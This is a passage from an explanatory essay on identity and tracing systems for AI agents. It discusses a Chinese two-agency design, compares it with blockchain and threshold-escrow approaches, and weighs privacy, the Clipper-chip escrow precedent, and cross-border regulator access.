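The penalty is also automatic, so it applies equally to an agent that reuses a ticket by accident. Once the secret is out, others can impersonate the holder, so later presentations are poor evidence against it. A fixed rule therefore suits offences that a computer can count, but an opener is needed for those that require judgement.

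### China's two-agency design

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a national identity system for agents in China that depends on two separate databases instead of an opener's key. The paper presents the system as an alternative to the usual industry practice, in which every agent has a name that its operator's platform can tie to a person.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has one database. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the economic planning agency, has the other. A user would register an agent like this:

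1. The user opens SIC's application, which redirects them to the ministry's identity service. The service checks their face and returns a confirmation and a *pairwise reference*, a number that is always the same for this person at SIC but different at every other organisation.
2. SIC gives the user a digital identifier without learning their name.
3. The user installs SIC's connector alongside the agent. The agent generates a key pair, and SIC signs a credential that links the public key to the user's identifier.
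4. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it makes a fresh presentation from the credential. The service learns that a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent, but not which one, and keeps the record.

To trace an agent, a legal authority compels SIC to hand over the reference for that agent, then compels the ministry to match the reference to a name. The ministry never learns about the agent and SIC never learns the name, even during a trace. For companies, the state's register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

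By contrast, the design in *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records the link between user and agent on a public blockchain. The design hides the user's legal identity, but anyone can look up which user record an agent belongs to.

The Chinese design hides the agent's owner, but every service sees the same public address, so the shop and the clinic could link the assistant's visits. An agent that books one household's appointments will also reveal its owner through its actions, as He and colleagues acknowledge. SIC can also link all of one person's agents, because they share a reference.

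The paper stresses that the separation between the two halves is institutional, not cryptographic. In a 3-of-5 group, two honest members cannot reveal an identity without a third, even if a court orders them to. The Chinese system has no technical control that blocks an improper request. Policy and law restrain the two agencies, which belong to the same state and had already worked together on an earlier project. Biometric Update reported that the ministry led RealDID, a real-name identity scheme, in cooperation with a blockchain network run by China's National Information Center, another English name for SIC.

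### Why a legal remedy needs a name

He and colleagues compare four ways to hold agents accountable. Operators or the public can watch what agents do, agents can build up reputations, technical limits can block harmful acts in advance, or someone can trace a harmful act to a specific legal person. They argue that only the last leads to a legal remedy. Someone who watches an anonymous agent commit fraud, however closely, still has nobody to sue. A bad reputation does not compensate the victim, and no set of limits stops every harm. Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because an AI system is not a legal person, so responsibility must fall on whoever it acts for.

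The argument is convincing for punishment and for orders to stop, but less so for compensation. An insurer, a forfeited deposit or a certifier that accepted liability could pay the patient without anyone learning who ran the agent. But such funds have limits, and the thief could continue under a new credential.

Tracing also requires evidence that a particular agent did a particular thing. He and colleagues call the set of recorded actions the *accountability surface* and describe four settings for it. Suppose an agent makes twelve requests to the clinic in one session, and one of them opens a stranger's record:

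| Setting | What the clinic can prove later |
|---|---|
| No attribution | Nothing about which agent it was |
| Per session | The agent connected; only the clinic's own log shows what it did |
| Per call | The agent made each of the twelve requests |
| Per message | The agent made the requests and signed the content of each message |

More detailed records are better evidence but let a service link more activity to one agent. A service that checks credentials on every call also cuts off an agent with a cancelled credential at its next request, while one that checks once per session could let the agent finish what it was doing. The Chinese system records each call to services that require accountability, and other services may accept calls without any proof. The paper leaves open whether agents will also sign the content of messages.

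At every setting, when an agent launches helper agents that share its connector, they also share its key, so a record cannot show which agent acted.

### Who describes the system, and whether it has launched

The paper's authors disclose that they all have a stake in the system. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which co-developed the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The other three work for SIC, CNNIC and the register of organisations. Since outsiders cannot examine the system, the weaknesses the authors concede are more credible than their assurance that every mechanism already works in internal tests.

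They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. Afterwards they meant to publish the number of agents and owners, the misuse observed, the number of traces and at least one candid account of a failure. They promised not to present a count of zero traces as a success, since it could mean that few people use the system. As of early December there seems to be no public record of a launch and no revised paper with measurements. They had warned that official clearance of the figures could take a long time, so this is not evidence that the launch slipped.

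Several other Chinese schemes are easy to confuse with this one. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that officials issued more than 2,000 traceable identity codes to agents at a conference in Beijing in July. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that a government research institute has opened its own agent identity network to the public. In November, eleven government departments issued rules, effective 1 March 2027, for a blockchain-based digital identity. The rules, published in full in Xinhua's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026), encourage using this identity for agents but do not mention He and colleagues' system.

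### The escrow debate

Storing identities for later disclosure is a form of *escrow*, which cryptographers have argued about since the United States proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip would have encrypted telephone calls with keys that the government could recover. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every key. The Chinese arrangement is similar, and so are the objections to it.

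A state that can compel both agencies can identify the owner of any agent, and could do so in bulk if its laws allowed. He and colleagues accept this, but argue that a trace still takes two separate demands, which leave records in two places. These records are a limited safeguard because each agency logs only its own step, nobody can combine the logs without getting both halves of the identity, and the owner isn't notified. A 3-of-5 group could do better if its members refused to act on a request until it appeared in a public log, since outsiders could then at least count the traces. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic threshold resists abuse better. They kept the institutional split because the ministry's service already returned anonymous references, and a threshold would have meant rebuilding national infrastructure.

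Officials may begin by tracing serious criminals and move on to minor infractions. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics, but do not report that any of these are in place. The system also lets SIC cancel all of a person's agents on a formal request from authorised agencies. The paper does not yet specify which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

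Registration is voluntary for now, and the November rules require services to keep it voluntary and forbid them to use identity checks for profiling. But unwire.hk's *內地數碼身份新規 2027 年 3 月 1 日施行 港澳居民可憑回鄉證申請* (2026) questions how much choice people will have as more services adopt the identity. It also notes that the June draft listed selective disclosure among users' rights, while the final text mentions it only in a definition. Market pressure may also push people to register if agents become common and most services demand the credential. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, the government wants adoption of smart devices and agents to rise from 40% in 2025 to over 90% by 2030.

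An opener's key is an attractive target because anyone who steals it can identify the holder behind every recorded presentation. He and colleagues answer that a thief who breaks into one agency gets either names without agents or agents without names. This is an advantage over a single database, but SIC's half would still reveal which agents share an owner, and if one of those agents revealed its owner, the thief could identify the owner of them all. They claim only partial success against the worry that escrow makes systems more complex and therefore easier to break. That worry has some historical support, since in 1994 Matt Blaze found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption while defeating its escrow. They have no technical answer to the objection that building such a system makes it easier for other governments to demand one.

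**Straw principals.** A criminal can pay or force someone else to pass the identity check. The trace then works correctly but leads to the wrong person, and non-frameability doesn't prevent this because the registration is genuine. The Chinese system checks a face only once, so one recruit can register any number of agents. He et al. expect a black market in such registrations and offer no full remedy. SIC could limit the number of agents per reference, because it can count them without knowing the name. Group signatures have the same weakness, and the certifier could set a similar limit.

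A further drawback is that victims cannot start a trace themselves. A patient whose records leaked, for example, must persuade an authority to start one to find out who is responsible. He et al. defend this restriction by arguing that any route open to victims would also be open to the companies from which the design hides people's identities.

### An opener for several countries

He and colleagues suggest choosing a design by asking who threatens the holder more. If companies are the greater threat, escrow with the state keeps the identity out of their reach. If the state is the greater threat, holders should control their own disclosures, as in the European Union's wallet. He and colleagues advise against escrow altogether where courts do not credibly restrain the authority that traces people. They decline to judge whether China passes this test.

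A developer that sells in several countries may face different conditions in each for revealing its identity. Its direct customers know its name, but other people may see only an anonymous proof. Suppose an insurer in Germany uses the developer's certified model without naming the supplier, and the model wrongly rejects a claim. The claimant's lawyer may need to know who built the model, and so may regulators in Singapore or China if the same thing happens there.

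The developer's home regulator could be the only opener, but foreign regulators would then depend on its goodwill. Alternatively, each presentation could carry the same identity encrypted to every regulator, adding about 48 bytes for each regulator after the first. Any regulator could then open every presentation, so a single regulator acting without restraint could expose the developer's customer list.

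Regulators from five countries could share a key with a threshold of three, so that no government could run a trace alone. But three of them would first have to agree on what counts as misuse, and there is little agreement so far. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) notes that there is no international consensus yet on managing agents' identities. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the agent economy will split between the two groups. Cooperation is possible on narrower matters, such as the pilot between Shanghai and Singapore for business registration mentioned in Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*.

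A private trustee, such as an audit firm, would have the same problem, because the courts where it is based could compel it. The certifier is an even worse choice because it already has the register of names.

The most workable arrangement is probably a separate opener for each market. A presentation to a German customer would include the developer's identity, encrypted with the German opener's public key, and the proof would show that the developer had used the right key. The customer already knows which country it is in, so the choice of key reveals nothing new. Within each country, a regulator, a court and a data-protection authority could share the decryption key so that two of the three had to agree before an identity was revealed. If one flaw harmed people in three countries, each country could trace the cases in its own market and then compare names under whatever agreements it had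 with the others. In a country without credible courts, the developer could sell under its own name or stay out of the market.
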